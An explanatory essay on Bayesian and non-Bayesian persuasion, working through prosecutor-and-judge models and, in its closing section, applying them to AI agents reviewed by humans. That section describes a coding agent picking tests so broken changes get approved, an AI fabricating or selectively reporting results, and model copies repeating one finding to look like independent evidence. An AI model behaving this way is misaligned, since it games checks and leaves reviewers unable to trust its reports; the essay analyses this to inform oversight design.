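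Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran review experiments on how individual irrationality affects markets in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005). In one design, participants acted as firms setting prices, and the experimenters announced a cut in the money supply that should have lowered every price. When firms earned more by pricing close to the others, prices fell slowly over many rounds, and the firms lost money in the meantime. When firms earned more by moving their prices in the opposite direction to the others, prices reached the new level almost at once. Both groups came from the same population, so the difference came from how their actions interacted rather than from how rational they were.

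### A prosecutor and a judge

In these examples, rational people adapt to the mistakes of others. A persuader goes further and chooses what others see. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least 50% likely.

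The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the inquiry. She acquits everyone if he learns nothing, and convicts the guilty 30% if his inquiry is conclusive.

He can do better with an inquiry that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so for a share x of innocent people too. When the result points to guilt, Bayes's rule gives the judge a belief of

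$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}$$

The prosecutor sets x, the share of innocent defendants for whom the inquiry points to guilt, at 3/7. This is the largest value at which a defendant is still at least 50% likely to be guilty when the inquiry points to guilt. It does so for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and for 3/7 of the 70% who are innocent, which is another 30%. A perfectly rational judge who understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing therefore convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

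She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had ignored the inquiry and acquitted everyone. The inquiry gives her nothing of value because the prosecutor has chosen the evidence so that she is only just willing to convict.

### A judge who moves only part of the way

Now suppose that the judge doesn't follow Bayes's rule. If the evidence justifies a belief of ν, she moves only a share λ of the way there from her starting point of 0.3:

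$$\text{her belief}=0.3+\lambda\,(\nu-0.3)$$

Psychologists call this conservative updating when λ is below 1. The judge convicts if ν is at least 0.3 + 0.2/λ, so at λ = 0.5 she needs evidence that makes guilt 70% likely. The prosecutor therefore has to design a more accurate inquiry that points to guilt for only 18% of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 43% of all defendants, and 87% of her verdicts are correct.

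| How far she moves (λ) | Evidence she needs | Defendants convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as far as she should | 43% | 69% | 61% |
| All the way (Bayes's rule) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Half-way | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| Two sevenths of the way | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| One fifth of the way | more than 100% | 0% | 70% |

The judge who overreacts does worse than she would with no evidence. The judge who moves two sevenths of the way does best, because only proof will persuade her and the prosecutor has to supply it. Evidence can neither mislead nor inform a judge who moves any less. Even proof of guilt raises the belief of the judge in the last row only to 44%, so she acquits everyone.

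Her mistakes improve her verdicts only because the prosecutor knows about them and adjusts his inquiry. If he instead ran the inquiry that works best on a Bayesian judge, the half-way judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time, no more often than the Bayesian.

### Which mistakes help the persuader

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, ask this about a large class of updating rules. The extremes are simple. A persuader does best with someone who believes whatever he suggests, and worst with someone who never changes her mind. They prove that if he wants the same decision whatever the facts are, as the prosecutor does, he always prefers a less conservative listener to a more conservative one.

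Other common mistakes help the prosecutor. De Clippel and Zhang cite evidence that real judges tend to neglect base rates, which here means underweighting the fact that most defendants are innocent. If the judge gives the 30% base rate of guilt only half its proper weight (formally, takes the square root of the odds), the prosecutor can implicate 65% of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 76% of all defendants and reaches the right verdict in 54% of cases.

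Correlation neglect is worse still. It means treating reports as independent when they repeat the same information. Suppose one test implicates every guilty defendant and 92% of innocent ones, so a positive result should raise the judge's belief in guilt only from 30% to 32%. If the prosecutor presents that result in ten reports and the judge counts each as separate evidence, her belief reaches 50%. She then convicts 94% of defendants, and only 36% of her verdicts are correct. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin that, with enough reports, a persuader can get almost everything he wants from such a listener.

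Rules for updating beliefs have no general ranking once the persuader's aims depend on the facts. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two different rules in a broad class, which includes Bayes's rule, some persuaders do better when the audience uses one and others do better when it uses the other. In their example, Abe, an employee, investigates whether a new venture will succeed, which has a 50% chance. His manager can then drop the venture, give it to Abe, or give it to Bob. She prefers Bob if the chance of success is above 80%, because the gains and losses are both larger under him. If Abe runs the venture, it is worth 1 to him if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, and the manager's interests match his.

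With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to keep his report vague. He designs the investigation so that good news means success is exactly 80% likely, because anything more convincing would send the job to Bob. Abe gets 0.25 on average. If the manager is conservative and moves only nine tenths of the way to the right belief, Abe can give her a more informative report, in which good news means success is 83% likely, and still keep the job. His average rises to 0.30, and the manager also gains because she launches fewer ventures that fail.

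A customer can also benefit from an unfair prejudice against a product. Suppose its quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the alternative is worth 0.6 to her. The seller decides what a free trial will reveal. If the customer is Bayesian, he reveals only whether the quality is above 0.2. The average quality above that point is 0.6, so she is just willing to buy. She ends up with 0.6 on average, the same as without the trial.

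If she instead gives a weight of one quarter to the idea that the product is worthless, the seller has to let the trial reveal whether the quality is above 0.6. She then buys only when the product is better than the alternative, and gets 0.68 on average, the best possible result. With a weight above 0.4, she never buys and is back to 0.6. A prejudice in the product's favor hurts her, and giving a weight of one tenth to the idea that it is perfect lowers her average to 0.56.

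Even letting a persuader interpret the evidence can help the listener. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* compares two effects of the listener's openness to that interpretation: it gives the persuader a reason to collect better information, but it also lets him distort what the listener concludes from it. Either effect can be larger. When the first is, both the persuader and the listener do better than they would if the listener followed Bayes's rule.

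### Presenting evidence in rounds

The results so far assume that the judge hears all the evidence at once. With a Bayesian judge, presenting it in stages makes no difference, because any series of inquiries has the same effect as one suitably designed inquiry. But Azrieli and Das (2025) prove in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a prosecutor facing a conservative judge always gains from more than one round.

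With the half-way judge, the first inquiry clears 57% of defendants, all of them innocent. A Bayesian judge would now be certain of their innocence, and no further evidence could change her mind. The half-way judge's belief in their guilt falls only to 15%. The prosecutor can therefore open a second inquiry into the same people that would implicate anyone guilty and 3% of the innocent. This is accurate enough to raise her belief in the guilt of those it implicates to 50%, so she convicts them. The conviction rate rises by nearly 2 percentage points, all of it from wrongful convictions.

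Repeated inquiries also weaken the protection that stubbornness gives the judge, though here she benefits. The judge who moves only one fifth of the way toward the correct belief acquits everyone after a single inquiry. If the prosecutor proves guilt twice, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty rises from 30% to 44% and then to 55%, and she convicts.

Azrieli and Das show that even an endless series of inquiries gives the prosecutor only limited power over judges like these, which isn't true for a judge who counts repeated evidence as new. In the example, the second inquiry raises the conviction rate from 43% to less than 45%, still far below the 60% for a Bayesian judge. But the prosecutor gains by exploiting the same bias that protected the judge in the first round, and someone who relies on being hard to convince may not notice when a persuader has found a way around it.

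### When the persuader is an AI

A coding agent that chooses which tests to run on its own work is much like the prosecutor. Suppose 30% of its changes are sound, and a reviewer approves any change that is at least as likely to be sound as broken. The agent can then get 60% of its changes approved without falsifying any results. It only needs to choose tests that all of the sound changes and three sevenths of the broken ones pass. Training on approval can lead the agent to choose such tests even if it doesn't plan to.

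Kamenica and Gentzkow's model best fits an AI persuading a reviewer when separate software runs the tests and records every result. The model's limits on persuasion depend on honest reporting and on a judge who knows how the persuader designed the inquiry. An AI that can invent results, or run twenty tests and mention three, faces no such limits unless the reviewer can find out. A reviewer who is hard to convince then doesn't necessarily get better evidence, because training rewards the AI for evidence that satisfies her, and inventing that evidence may be easier than getting it from real tests.

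Skepticism also makes decisions less accurate when the AI is honest but its evidence is imperfect. Suppose an honest investigator has a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result makes guilt 63% likely, so a Bayesian judge follows the test and is right 80% of the time. The half-way judge's belief reaches only 47%, so she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. Participants who distrusted AI faced a similar trade-off in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures.

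If the investigator turns out to be the prosecutor, she still gains nothing over the Bayesian judge if this test is also the best he has. He can't meet her standard either, so she is again right 70% of the time. The Bayesian judge is also right 70% of the time, because the prosecutor blurs the test until her accuracy falls to that level. Being hard to convince is an advantage only if the persuader could provide stronger evidence and would otherwise choose not to.

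The half-way judge's advantage comes from holding out for better evidence, which a judge can do without misjudging evidence. A Bayesian judge would be right every time if she could bind herself in advance to convict only on proof, because the prosecutor would then have to run a conclusive inquiry to win any case. Intending to be strict isn't enough, because once she has seen evidence that makes guilt 70% likely, convicting is the better choice by her own standards, and the prosecutor knows it. As in the game with paperclips and staples, a person who picks the best action at each moment can do worse than one who follows a better overall strategy.

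A developer can impose such a rule on reviewers, for instance by deciding before any results arrive which tests an AI's work must pass and how well. This protects reviewers as a stubborn judge would, without relying on anyone's bias, but it has the same drawback when an honest AI can't meet the standard. It also doesn't stop people from miscounting the evidence. An AI can easily word one finding in ten ways, and several copies of the same model can present it as if they had reached it independently. A reviewer who counts these as ten separate findings may believe that the work has met her strict standard when it hasn't.
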